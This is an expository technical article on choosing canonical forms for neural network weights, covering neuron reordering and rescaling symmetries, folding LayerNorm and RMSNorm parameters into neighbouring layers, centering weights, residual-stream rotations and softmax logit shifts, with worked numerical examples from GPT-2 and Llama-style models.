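# Choosing a standard form for neural network weights before analyzing or comparing networks

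## Why different weights can compute the same function

A neural network's weights are the numbers it uses in the multiplications and additions that turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights, and they determine the output for every possible input. But in nearly every architecture in use, infinitely many weight settings give exactly the same outputs. A quantity calculated from the weights, such as the norm of a matrix, a ranking of neurons, or the distance between two networks, therefore depends partly on which of those settings training happened to reach. A canonical form is a standard setting that a fixed rule picks from all the equivalent ones.

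Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that routine engineering steps after training also change a model's weights without changing its function. Quantization tools, which store weights at lower precision, even out the weight ranges of neighbouring layers before rounding. Some compression methods rotate a model's internal vectors before deleting parts of them. An analysis run after these steps therefore works on weights that an unrelated tool has altered.

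### Layers, ReLU and the residual stream

A layer takes a row vector x and computes xW + b, where the matrix W has one row per input and one column per output, and b is a vector of biases. Between two layers stands a nonlinear activation, which acts on each number separately. The simplest common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. A network with one hidden layer computes

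y = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂.

Hidden neuron i owns column i of W₁ (its incoming weights), entry i of b₁ and row i of W₂ (its outgoing weights).

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through its reading weights and adds its result back through its writing weights. Feed-forward layers have the hidden-layer form above and treat each token separately, while attention layers carry information from one token to another. The unembedding W_U turns the final residual vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

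### The exact symmetries

A function-preserving reparameterization is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known ones, and four kinds matter here.

The most general way to change the weights without changing the function is to reorder hidden neurons. If two neurons swap places along with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, the output is a sum of the same terms in a different order. With a permutation matrix P, the new weights are W₁P, b₁P and PᵀW₂. This works for any activation that acts on each neuron separately in the same way. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings. The feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, have 3,072 neurons each, and 3,072! has more than 9,000 digits. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces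 and Modules*, count 301 sets of coordinates in that model that can be reordered independently: one for each feed-forward layer, two for each attention head, and one for the residual stream. The residual stream has only one set because all layers add to the same vector, so reordering its coordinates requires a matching change to every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. Whole attention heads can also swap places.

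Whether rescaling a neuron's weights can preserve the network's function depends on the activation. For any c > 0, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged. Each hidden neuron therefore has one positive scaling factor that can be chosen freely, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes. In a deeper network, a weight between two hidden neurons is multiplied by the receiving neuron's factor and divided by the sending neuron's.

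Smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU allow no rescaling, and tanh allows only flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. But rescaling is still possible in Llama-style language models, which use a gated layer called SwiGLU. This layer multiplies two projections of the input coordinate by coordinate, and only one of them passes through an activation. The other (the "up" projection) enters linearly, and Kim points out that rescaling any of its columns can be offset by inversely rescaling the matching row of the "down" matrix that follows.

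Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, and the constant can differ between inputs. Adding one vector u to every column of W_U shifts every logit by xu, so it doesn't change the probabilities either. It does change the logits, so this reparameterization preserves the function only if "output" means the probabilities.

Changing basis is possible wherever two matrices act only through their product. An attention head computes a query xW_Q and a key xW_K for each token, and it scores a pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. The score depends on the two matrices only through W_QW_Kᵀ, so one can replace W_Q by W_QG and W_K by W_KG⁻ᵀ for any invertible matrix G, since G and its inverse cancel in the product. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) describes how biases on the queries and keys transform along with their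 matrices. The same freedom exists for the head's value matrix W_V, which determines what the head copies from a token, and its output matrix W_O, which writes the copy to the residual stream. It also exists for the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter, which is commonly used to fine-tune a model by training few parameters.

Real architectures reduce this freedom. Many language models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position, and G must commute with those rotations. *GaugeQuant* (2026) derives that G can then rotate coordinates only within separate pairs, though it can still scale a whole head's queries up and its keys down. The value–output pair keeps its full freedom, except that heads that share a value matrix must also share G.

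| Symmetry | New weights | Why the output stays the same | Size of the freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | W₁P, b₁P, PᵀW₂ | The activation treats every neuron alike | d! orderings per layer |
| Rescaling ReLU neurons | W₁D, b₁D, D⁻¹W₂, with D diagonal and positive | ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for c > 0 | One positive number per neuron |
| Shifting all logits | u added to every column of W_U | Softmax cancels a common constant | One vector as wide as the residual stream |
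| Query–key basis change | W_QG, W_KG⁻ᵀ | Scores depend only on W_QW_Kᵀ | An invertible matrix per head, fewer with rotary embeddings |
| Value–output basis change | W_VG, G⁻¹W_O | The head's output depends only on W_VW_O | An invertible matrix per value matrix |

In an attention head without rotary embeddings, the key bias has no effect, because adding a vector to it changes all of a given query's scores by the same amount, and softmax cancels that change. Normalization layers also allow different weights to compute the same function. Two steps remove this freedom: folding, which absorbs the normalization layer's gain and shift into the next layer, and centering, which subtracts a mean from the weights.

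### Orbits, invariants and canonical forms

A set of function-preserving reparameterizations forms a group if the changes can be combined and undone. A network's orbit under such a group is the set of all weight settings reachable from it through these changes. The orbit under reordering alone is a finite set of points, while the orbit under rescaling is a continuous surface that stretches to infinity.

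An invariant is a quantity with the same value for every member of an orbit. A canonical form is the one member that a fixed rule selects, whichever member one starts from. Physicists call imposing such a rule gauge fixing, and other fields with redundant parameters have adopted the name. In *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write one model of how strongly a bacterial protein binds DNA under three such rules, or gauges. The individual parameters differ between gauges, but the predictions and the difference between any two letters' parameters at the same position are invariants. They also caution that penalizing parameter size during fitting is not a substitute for gauge fixing. The penalty selects a gauge but also changes the predictions, whereas gauge fixing changes only the parameters.

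*The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) examined a network with hand-built weights alongside trained networks and found that the hand-built weights were unusually large. It then replaced each network's weights with the lowest-energy weights that compute the same function, and compared the results.

Write θ for a weight setting and c(θ) for the result of a proposed rule. The rule has to pass three tests:

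1. It preserves the function: c(θ) and θ give the same output for every input.
2. It gives the same result from every member of the orbit: if θ′ is a reordered or rescaled copy of θ, then c(θ′) = c(θ).
3. Applying it twice changes nothing more: c(c(θ)) = c(θ).

A rule for putting weights in a standard form should preserve the network's function, give the same result for all equivalent weights, and change nothing when applied again. Bad rules can meet some of these requirements. Halving every ReLU neuron's incoming weights and doubling its outgoing ones preserves the function, but the result depends on the starting weights, and applying the rule again changes them again. Leaving the weights as they are preserves the function and is stable under repetition, but equivalent networks keep their different weights. Setting all weights to zero gives the same result from any starting weights, but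 it doesn't preserve the function.

*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) uses a slightly stricter definition, which requires c(θ) to lie in the orbit of θ. Any correct implementation then passes the third test, because c(θ) and θ are in the same orbit and so have the same canonical form. The test is still worth running because it takes almost no compute and catches programming errors.

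They also prove that no canonical form under reordering is continuous for lists of two or more vectors with at least two entries each. Sorting a list of plain numbers is continuous, in that a small change in the numbers makes only a small change in the sorted list. But a hidden neuron has a vector of weights, so every rule for ordering neurons has places where a tiny change in the weights makes the canonical form jump.

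### A two-neuron example

Consider two networks with one input, two hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases. Network A has incoming weights (3, −1) and outgoing weights (2, 1). Network B has incoming weights (−4, 6) and outgoing weights (1/4, 1). For input x they compute

A: 2·ReLU(3x) + ReLU(−x) = 6·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

B: ¼·ReLU(−4x) + ReLU(6x) = ReLU(−x) + 6·ReLU(x)

which is the same function. As lists of parameters they look unrelated. A is (3, −1, 2, 1), B is (−4, 6, ¼, 1), and the distance between them is √(7² + 7² + 1.75²) ≈ 10.05.

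We can balance each neuron by rescaling it so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norm. If a neuron has incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, both weights then have absolute value √|wa| and keep their original signs. Written as (incoming, outgoing) pairs, the neurons of A become (√6, √6) and (−1, 1), and those of B become (−1, 1) and (√6, √6). Both networks now contain the same two neurons, but in opposite order, so their parameter lists are still about 5.29 apart. Sorting the neurons by norm, largest first, gives both networks the parameter list (√6, −1, √6, 1), and the distance becomes 0.

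Both steps are necessary. Sorting the neurons by the size of their incoming weights without balancing first would line them up in this example, but the networks' weights would still be about 4.42 apart.

### Three ways to deal with the redundancy

Computing a canonical form, as in the example, requires only one network at a time. The result is itself a set of weights, so one can run it, store it and compare it with any number of others. *Discrete Moving Frames, Semi-Algebraic Invariants and the Graph Canonization Problem* (2026) shows in a general setting that two points have the same canonical form exactly when they lie in the same orbit.

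An invariant avoids the choice. In the example, one could record the product of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, ignoring order, which gives 6 and −1 for both networks. For an attention head, the natural invariant is the product W_VW_O, which *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) treats as the identifiable quantity. But an invariant can have more entries than the weights themselves. In GPT-2 Small, W_VW_O has 768 × 768 entries, six times as many as W_V and W_O combined. An invariant may also be too coarse to distinguish neurons that compute different functions. A neuron with weights (3, 2) and one with weights (−3, −2) both have the product 6, although the first responds only to positive inputs and the second only to negative ones.

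Alignment permutes or otherwise transforms one network to bring its weights as close as possible to another's. In *Sequencing the Neurome*, Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024) reconstructed a hidden network's weights from its outputs for queried inputs, then used alignment to check the result. They searched the equivalent copies of their reconstruction for the one closest to the original and measured its remaining error. They warned that rescaling could still make the mean error misleadingly low if the matrix with more entries received the smaller weights, so they reported each matrix's error separately.

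An alignment is specific to the two networks being aligned. If networks B and C are each aligned to A, they may not be as close to each other as they could be. Practical methods also only approximate the best alignment. In *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*, Erdogan (2025) aligned all his networks to one reference to settle the order of the neurons, then normalized each neuron's incoming weights. Normalization removes the rescaling freedom exactly, but alignment removes the reordering freedom only to the extent that the alignment method succeeds, so he then processed the weights with a model that does not depend on neuron order.

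### Equal functions with different canonical forms

A canonical form removes only the symmetries it was built for. Kozyra and Bronstein distinguish universal symmetries, which hold at every weight setting, from accidental ones, which exist only at particular weight values. The symmetries in the table above are all universal. Accidental symmetries usually come from dead or duplicate neurons.

A ReLU neuron is dead if its input is never positive. Its output is then always zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the function the network computes. Balancing and sorting treat those arbitrary values like any others.

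Duplicate neurons cause a similar problem. If the first neuron of network A is split into two copies, each with incoming weight 3, the copies can share the outgoing weight of 2 as 1.5 and 0.5 or as 1 and 1 without changing the function. After balancing and sorting, these two versions are still about 0.90 apart, because no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other.

How often different weights compute the same function depends on the architecture. Mathematicians proved in the early 1990s that, under known conditions, two tanh networks compute the same function only if reordering neurons and flipping signs turns one network's weights into the other's. ReLU networks can have further "hidden" symmetries. Zhao and colleagues review several mechanisms that produce them, as well as experiments from 2023 in which networks without hidden symmetries became more common as width increased and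 rarer as depth increased.

Two networks with identical canonical forms compute the same function, but networks with different forms may do so too, because a dead neuron's outgoing weights can differ without affecting the output. When the forms differ, the networks' outputs must be compared to determine whether the functions also differ.

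## Folding normalization parameters into neighbouring weights

A transformer normalizes the residual vector before passing it to each layer, so that the layer's inputs keep a steady size no matter what earlier layers have added to the residual stream. The normalization has a learned gain and shift, and in most language models a linear layer comes directly after it. The gain and the linear layer's weights scale the same coordinates, so a large gain with small weights can compute exactly the same function as a small gain with large weights. Folding removes this ambiguity by moving the gain and shift into the linear layer.

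### The four steps of LayerNorm

LayerNorm, the normalization in GPT-2, takes one token's vector x with d coordinates and works in four steps:

1. Subtract the mean of the coordinates: x₁ = x − mean(x).
2. Divide by the standard deviation: x₂ = x₁/σ(x), where σ(x) is the square root of the mean of x₁'s squared coordinates.
3. Multiply each coordinate by its gain: x₃ = x₂diag(γ), where diag(γ) is the square matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
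4. Add the shift: x₄ = x₃ + β.

Only the division is nonlinear. Write 𝟏 for a column of d ones. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying x by the fixed matrix M = I − 𝟏𝟏ᵀ/d, the gain is multiplication by another fixed matrix, and the shift adds a fixed vector. The division behaves differently, because doubling x doubles both x₁ and σ(x) and so leaves x₂ where it was, whereas a linear map would double its output. (Implementations add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, so this is very slightly off for inputs close to zero.)

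Whatever the input, x₂ has mean zero and length √d.

### Folding the gain and the shift

The linear layer that reads x₄ computes

x₄W + b = (x₂diag(γ) + β)W + b = x₂·diag(γ)W + (b + βW).

The right-hand side is a linear layer applied directly to x₂, with weights and bias

W_eff = diag(γ)W and b_eff = b + βW.

Folding multiplies row i of W by γᵢ and turns the shift into a constant added to each output. *FlashNorm* (Graef, Makraduli and colleagues, 2024) proves both formulas and reports that folding Llama-3.1-8B changed its perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) only from 8.0668 to 8.0672.

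The product βW uses the original W, so the shift β has to be folded into the bias before the gain γ is folded into the weights. Using the folded weights W_eff instead would wrongly multiply β by γ.

One normalization layer usually feeds several matrices, and all of them must absorb the same gain. For Llama-style models, *DFRot* (2024) lists the query, key and value matrices, and the up and gate matrices of the feed-forward layer. Skipping any of these makes the folded model compute a different function from the original.

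Some models have no query, key or value biases to which βW can be added. The `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module of TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models, creates the missing biases for this purpose. In a head without rotary embeddings, key biases have no effect, so the new key bias, which holds β's contribution to the keys, can be omitted without changing the function.

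### Why γ = 1 is a choice

Let W be any matrix that is applied to the normalized vector. For any invertible diagonal matrix D, we can replace γ by γD, β by βD, and each such W by D⁻¹W. D and D⁻¹ cancel, so diag(γ)W, βW, and the network's outputs stay the same. We can also add any vector v to β and subtract vW from b without changing the outputs. Settings related by these changes belong to one orbit, and folding selects the member with γ = 1 and β = 0.

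A gain of 10 on some coordinate doesn't by itself mean that the layer relies heavily on that coordinate, because the same layer could have a gain of 1 there and weights ten times as large. Ranking coordinates by the gain γ alone therefore depends on an arbitrary split of the scale between γ and the weights.

One could also get a canonical form that passes the same three tests by rescaling the row of reading weights for each coordinate to norm 1 and keeping its size in a positive gain. Setting γ = 1 has the advantage of removing the gain from the formulas, which makes rotations of the residual stream much easier to write down.

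If the gain for coordinate i is exactly zero, no invertible D can turn it into 1, but the folding formula still works and sets row i of W_eff to zero. The original weights in that row could have had any values, since the layer never received coordinate i.

### Removing the mean of each column

Some changes to W_eff still have no effect on the network's output. Each neuron's weights form one column of the matrix, and adding a constant c to every weight in that column changes the neuron's input by c times the sum of x₂'s coordinates, which is always zero. The mean of each column is therefore arbitrary, and each feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 of these means.

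Centering the reading weights means subtracting from each column its own mean:

W_c = MW_eff.

Of all the columns that differ only by a constant, the one with mean zero is the shortest, so the rule selects the same column wherever it starts. It has to come after folding, because the gain generally destroys the zero mean of x₂. (Centering the writing weights is a different operation, on matrices at the other end of the layer.)

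Suppose a neuron with weights (1, 2, 3) takes its input from a LayerNorm with γ = (2, 1, 1) and no shift. For the LayerNorm input x = (5, 2, 2), the mean is 3 and σ(x) is √2, so x₂ = (2, −1, −1)/√2. The table gives the neuron's output for this input in four equivalent versions.

| Version | Gain | Weights | Norm of weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 3) | 3.74 | −0.71 |
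| Another member of the orbit | (1, 2, 3) | (2, 1, 1) | 2.45 | −0.71 |
| Folded | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 3) | 4.12 | −0.71 |
| Folded and centered | (1, 1, 1) | (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) | 0.82 | −0.71 |

The outputs also match for every other input. Centering before folding would have given the wrong output, −3.54, for the same input, because centering changes the weights from (1, 2, 3) to (−1, 0, 1) and folding then changes them to (−2, 0, 1).

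Folding raised the neuron's norm. Centering then cut it to about a fifth, because nearly all of the folded neuron's squared norm (16.33 out of 17) lay along the all-ones direction, where x₂ never has a component. Unlike the earlier norms, the centered norm determines the largest value that x₂W_c can take for a neuron. Because x₂ has length √d and mean zero, this maximum is √d times the centered norm, here √3 × 0.82 ≈ 1.41. The same calculation with the folded but uncentered weights gives 7.14, which no input can produce.

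Changes of this size also affect measures built on weight norms. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) reports that preprocessing the weights in this way substantially changes one common score of how strongly attention heads feed into each other.

### RMSNorm

According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, while classical vision transformers have kept LayerNorm. Zhang and Sennrich proposed RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) as a variant of LayerNorm that takes less compute, arguing that subtracting the mean contributes little to training. RMSNorm divides x by RMS(x), the square root of the mean of its squared coordinates, and multiplies the result by γ, with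 no shift.

The gain γ folds in the same way, with W_eff = diag(γ)W. The outputs of RMSNorm lie on an ellipsoid because γ stretches a sphere along the coordinate axes, and folding γ into W restores the sphere. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) uses this to treat RMSNorm followed by attention as a projection onto the unit sphere followed by attention with different parameters.

However, centering the reading weights is wrong for these models. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so the normalized vector can have a nonzero mean, and the all-ones component of a neuron's weights then affects its output. If the network above used RMSNorm, the folded weights (2, 2, 3) would give 20/√11 ≈ 6.03 for the input (5, 2, 2). Centering them would change that to −0.30. The TransformerLens documentation tells users to switch off this step for RMSNorm.

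### The final normalization and tied embeddings

The last normalization layer sits just before the unembedding, so its gain γ can be folded into W_U, which becomes diag(γ)W_U. If the layer also has a shift β, it becomes a bias vector βW_U, computed with the original W_U, which adds a fixed amount to each token's logit regardless of input.

Many models, including GPT-2, use the rows of the embedding matrix W_E as the starting vectors for input tokens and reuse its transpose as the unembedding W_U. Folding γ into the unembedding breaks this tie, because W_U becomes diag(γ)W_Eᵀ. The embedding can't be scaled by the same factor, because it writes to the residual stream and every layer would then read a different vector.

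The final gain γ is therefore not redundant in a tied model. Moving a factor from γ to W_U leaves the function of an untied model unchanged, but in a tied model it also rescales the embeddings, and in general no tied network with γ = 1 computes the same function. Folding preserves the function only if the model stores the embedding and unembedding matrices separately. For GPT-2 Small, with 50,257 tokens and 768 coordinates, this means storing about 38.6 million more numbers, and any further training would change the two matrices differently.

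Folding also changes the dot product between two tokens' unembedding vectors, which now weights coordinate i by γᵢ². Two tokens may therefore look more similar in the folded W_U than in W_E, or less similar.

### Batch normalization

Image networks often use batch normalization, which computes a mean and a standard deviation for each channel over a batch of examples rather than over the coordinates of one vector. These statistics change with the batch during training, but at inference the network uses fixed running averages μ and s instead. Every step of the layer is then linear apart from the added constants, so the entire layer can be folded into the neighbouring weights and biases.

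Batch normalization usually sits between a linear or convolutional layer and a nonlinear activation, so its parameters are folded into the preceding layer. Folding multiplies column j of that layer's W by γⱼ/sⱼ and changes its bias from bⱼ to (bⱼ − μⱼ)γⱼ/sⱼ + βⱼ. For example, a channel with weights (1, 2), no bias, μ = 4, s = 2, γ = 6 and β = 1 folds into weights (3, 6) and bias −11.

Folding also removes an ambiguity in the scale of the preceding layer's weights. Doubling the channel's weights would double μ and s, leaving both the normalized output and W/s unchanged. Graef and colleagues describe this kind of folding as standard practice when engineers deploy or quantize a network.

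### When normalization comes after a sublayer

The discussion so far applies to *pre-norm* networks, now the more common kind, where the normalized vector goes only into the next layer's weights. The original transformer and the BERT family of text models from 2018 onwards are *post-norm*. They add a layer's output to the residual vector and then normalize the sum, so the normalized vector goes both into the next layer's weights and along the residual connection to the next addition.

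The next layer's weights can absorb the gain γ on their own path, but the residual connection has no weights to absorb it. *Outlier Suppression* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) multiplies γ into the next layer's weights and separately multiplies the signal on the residual connection by γ. This moves the gain without removing it from the network. The normalization step still adds a shift of β/γ, so every gain must be nonzero.

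Wei and colleagues moved γ to reduce quantization error. In BERT-type models, a few coordinates had very large values, and γ amplified them further. They compared 6-bit values with the originals after each of the 12 attention layers in a BERT model for sentiment classification. The cosine similarity ranged from 93.3 to 98.6 percent before the move and from 98.7 to 99.4 percent after it. Both versions compute the same function at full precision, so the extra rounding error came from the placement of γ.

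In models with *sandwich* normalization, the gain on each layer's output can't be folded into neighbouring weights. These models normalize before each layer and again at its output, before adding the result to the stream. If y is the output of the layer's last matrix, the stream receives (y/RMS(y))diag(γ). Moving the gain γ backwards into that matrix would change RMS(y), and with it every coordinate of the result. It can't move forwards either, because the result goes straight into the shared stream. The gain should be kept anyway, since it determines how strongly the layer writes to each coordinate. The overall size of the last matrix is arbitrary if there is no output bias, because multiplying the matrix by any positive number leaves y/RMS(y) unchanged.

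*Pangu Light* (2025) removes the output normalization by replacing the changing factor 1/RMS(y) with an average. This leaves a constant multiplier for each coordinate, which the preceding matrix can absorb. The replacement reduces the computation needed for inference, but it is an approximation that changes the model's outputs, so it isn't a step towards a canonical form.

Some recent models, including Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, also normalize queries and keys after computing them. The gains from these normalizations feed into a dot product rather than a linear layer. Without rotary embeddings, only the product of the query gain and the key gain matters at each coordinate, so one can multiply the key gain by the query gain and then set the query gain to 1. Rotary embeddings generally prevent this, because the rotation mixes coordinates with different gains before the dot product.

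### The factor that folding cannot remove

After folding and centering, LayerNorm and the linear layer behind it reduce to

xW_c/σ(x) + b_eff.

The numerator no longer includes the mean subtraction because W_c already contains it. In the example, xW_c is −1 for the input (5, 2, 2), and dividing by √2 gives −0.71.

No choice of weights can absorb 1/σ(x), because weights are constants and this factor differs for each token. The division can usually only be moved to a later step. Graef and colleagues compute the matrix product first and divide afterwards, which lets hardware compute the product and σ(x) in parallel. The division must happen before the layer adds its bias. In a feed-forward layer with ReLU and no biases, they can postpone it to the end of the layer, because scaling ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. The factor drops out entirely for queries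 and keys that have no biases and that the model normalizes again, because the later normalization cancels any positive scale.

A folded neuron's output can't be split into independent contributions from each layer. The residual vector is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs, so xW_c splits into one term per layer, but σ(x) depends on the whole vector. Suppose another layer adds (5, −5, 0) to the stream in the example. This vector has mean zero and is orthogonal to the neuron's centered weights, so xW_c remains −1. But σ(x) rises from 1.41 to 5.35, which shrinks the neuron's output from −0.71 to −0.19.

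Researchers often freeze σ(x) at its value for one particular input, which makes the layer linear. This lets them divide the model's actual output exactly into contributions, but it only approximates what the model would have output without one of them, because removing a contribution would also have changed σ(x).

### The rotations that remain

Folding settles the gain, the shift and (for LayerNorm) the column means. It doesn't settle the coordinate system of the residual stream.

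Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning that QQᵀ = I. Multiplying by Q rotates a vector or reflects it without changing its length; the compression literature says "rotation" for both, as *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) notes. Since RMS(x) depends only on the length of x, an RMSNorm with γ = 1 has the property

RMSNorm(xQ) = RMSNorm(x)Q.

One can therefore replace the embedding W_E by W_E Q, every writing matrix W by WQ and every output bias b by bQ, so that the stream carries xQ instead of x. Replacing every reading matrix W by QᵀW, and W_U by QᵀW_U, undoes the rotation wherever a matrix reads from the stream. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that the resulting network is equivalent to the original for any orthogonal Q. All layers must use the same Q because they share one stream. Reordering the stream's coordinates is the special case in which Q is a permutation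 matrix.

The freedom is large because a d × d orthogonal matrix has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, or about 8.4 million for a stream with 4,096 coordinates.

Folding the gains first keeps the recipe this simple. An unfolded gain would multiply the rotated coordinates instead of the original ones, and QᵀW would no longer undo the rotation. Sandwich normalization removes most of the freedom to rotate, because its output gain would have to become diag(γ)Q, which is no longer a separate multiplier for each coordinate. If the gains all differ in size, only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates are still allowed.

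LayerNorm allows fewer rotations than RMSNorm because it also subtracts the mean, and the rotation must not interfere with that step. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) gives the condition as R𝟏 = 𝟏. The mean of xR is xR𝟏/d, so under this condition it equals the mean of x. In the three-coordinate example, LayerNorm allows only rotations around the axis through (1, 1, 1), so only the angle can vary, while RMSNorm allows rotations around any axis.

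The restriction can be avoided by replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm. The two give the same output if everything written to the stream has zero mean, because subtracting the mean then does nothing. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) shows this for a linear layer whose weights are centered. SliceGPT uses this equivalence to convert LayerNorm models to RMSNorm, and can then rotate them freely. How much freedom remains therefore depends on whether the original architecture must be kept.

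Compression methods use these rotations. SliceGPT rotates the stream to align its coordinates with the directions in which the activations vary most, then deletes the coordinates that vary least. It uses a different rotation for each layer, which requires extra matrices on the residual connections. The SliceGPT paper (January 2024) reported removing up to 25 percent of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99 percent of its performance on zero-shot tasks. Later work has found that variation is a poor guide to which coordinates can be deleted. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) also considers how sensitive the model's output is to each direction. At a 30 percent pruning rate on Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity rose from 11.76 to 57.17 with SliceGPT and to 30.14 with the output-aware method.

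*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) instead uses rotation to make activations easier to store in 4 bits, which is hard because a few coordinates of the residual stream tend to hold values far larger than the rest. A randomized rotation spreads these outliers over all coordinates without changing the full-precision model's outputs. With additional rotations inside the layers, quantizing Llama 2 70B to 4 bits raised its perplexity by at most 0.47.

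The outliers thus depend on the coordinates that training arrived at. The same function can be computed without them, so a ranking of residual coordinates by size describes the weight setting rather than the function. The outliers are still a clue about how training works, since a random member of the orbit would almost never have them.

There is no standard rule for choosing a rotation. SliceGPT comes close by aligning the coordinates with the directions of greatest variation, but the result depends on the text used to measure the variation, and it is not unique when several directions vary equally. Most analyses keep the coordinates that training produced, so two folded copies of the same model can still have very different matrices if someone has rotated one of them.

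## Centering writing weights and the unembedding

After the gain and shift of each normalization layer are folded, other weights still contain constants that don't affect the output probabilities. A later LayerNorm removes some of these constants, and softmax cancels others. Value biases affect the output only through their sum with another bias. GPT-2 allows an exact correction for each of these, but many newer models allow only some of these corrections.

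### The direction that LayerNorm removes

Suppose that every layer receives the residual vector through a LayerNorm, and that a final LayerNorm comes before the unembedding. Adding a constant c to all d coordinates of the residual vector x raises their mean by c, so subtracting the mean gives the same result as before. The standard deviation is also the same, and therefore

LayerNorm(x + c𝟏ᵀ) = LayerNorm(x).

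Layers only add to the stream, so the constant stays there, and each later LayerNorm removes it again. A writing matrix can thus put any multiple of the all-ones vector into the stream without affecting the output. Centering the writing weights takes this component out:

W′ = WM and b′ = bM, with M = I − 𝟏𝟏ᵀ/d.

Multiplying W by M on the right subtracts each row's mean from that row. (Centering the reading weights uses M on the left and subtracts each column's mean.) The residual vector changes from x to xM, but LayerNorm gives the same output for both. Every layer therefore receives the same normalized input and adds the same vector as before, minus that vector's mean.

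The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%* subtracts the following means. GPT-2 Small has 97,385 of them in total.

| Weights | What to subtract | Means in GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding W_E | The mean of each token's row | 50,257 |
| Position embedding W_pos | The mean of each position's row | 1,024 |
| Attention output W_O | The mean of each row, in every head | 768 per layer |
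| Attention output bias b_O | Its mean | 1 per layer |
| Feed-forward output W_out | The mean of each neuron's row | 3,072 per layer |
| Feed-forward output bias b_out | Its mean | 1 per layer |

For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are (4, 1, 1), their mean is 2, so centering changes them to (2, −1, −1). Their norm falls from 4.24 to 2.45. If the stream contains only this vector, LayerNorm turns both versions into (1.41, −0.71, −0.71).

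### When centering the writing weights fails

RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so it turns (4, 1, 1) into (1.63, 0.41, 0.41) but turns the centered vector (2, −1, −1) into (1.41, −0.71, −0.71). Centering the writing weights of a Llama or Qwen model, which uses RMSNorm, would therefore change the function the model computes.

Centering the writing weights is exact only if every part of the network that uses the residual vector applies LayerNorm to it first. The January 2025 version of TransformerLens skipped this step for RMSNorm models and for models with LayerNorm in their layers but RMSNorm before the unembedding. The later code in *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) also skips it for OLMo 2, whose layers take in the raw residual vector and normalize their own outputs instead. Another exception is the Shortformer design, which adds position vectors to the inputs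 of the query and key matrices instead of to the residual stream.

Centering the writing weights works for post-norm models such as BERT, because the LayerNorm after each residual addition removes the mean of the attention or feed-forward output before any other layer uses the sum.

*Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* gives an algorithm for deciding whether RMSNorm can replace a particular LayerNorm in a network of any structure. The algorithm starts at the LayerNorm and traces the computation backwards, following every branch where vectors are added and continuing through multiplication by a constant. The replacement works if every branch reaches a linear layer before it reaches a concatenation or a nonlinear operation such as ReLU, because centering a linear layer's weights gives its output a mean of zero. Replacing LayerNorm in this way made inference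 2 to 12 percent faster.

This test is stricter than centering requires. Replacing a LayerNorm works only if every vector that feeds into it has mean zero, whereas centering one writing matrix requires only a LayerNorm on every path out of it.

### Subtracting the vocabulary mean from W_U

Softmax gives token i the probability exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where z is the vector of logits. Adding a constant a to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(a), so the probability stays the same.

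Let V be the number of tokens, ū = W_U𝟏/V the mean of the columns of W_U, and b̄ the mean of the unembedding bias b_U. Centering the unembedding gives

W_U′ = W_U − ū𝟏ᵀ and b_U′ = b_U − b̄𝟏ᵀ.

If x is now the normalized vector that enters the unembedding, the new logits are

z′ = xW_U′ + b_U′ = z − (xū + b̄)𝟏ᵀ.

The number in parentheses is the mean of the old logits. One fixed change to the weights therefore gives logits with mean zero for every input, even though the mean it removes differs between inputs.

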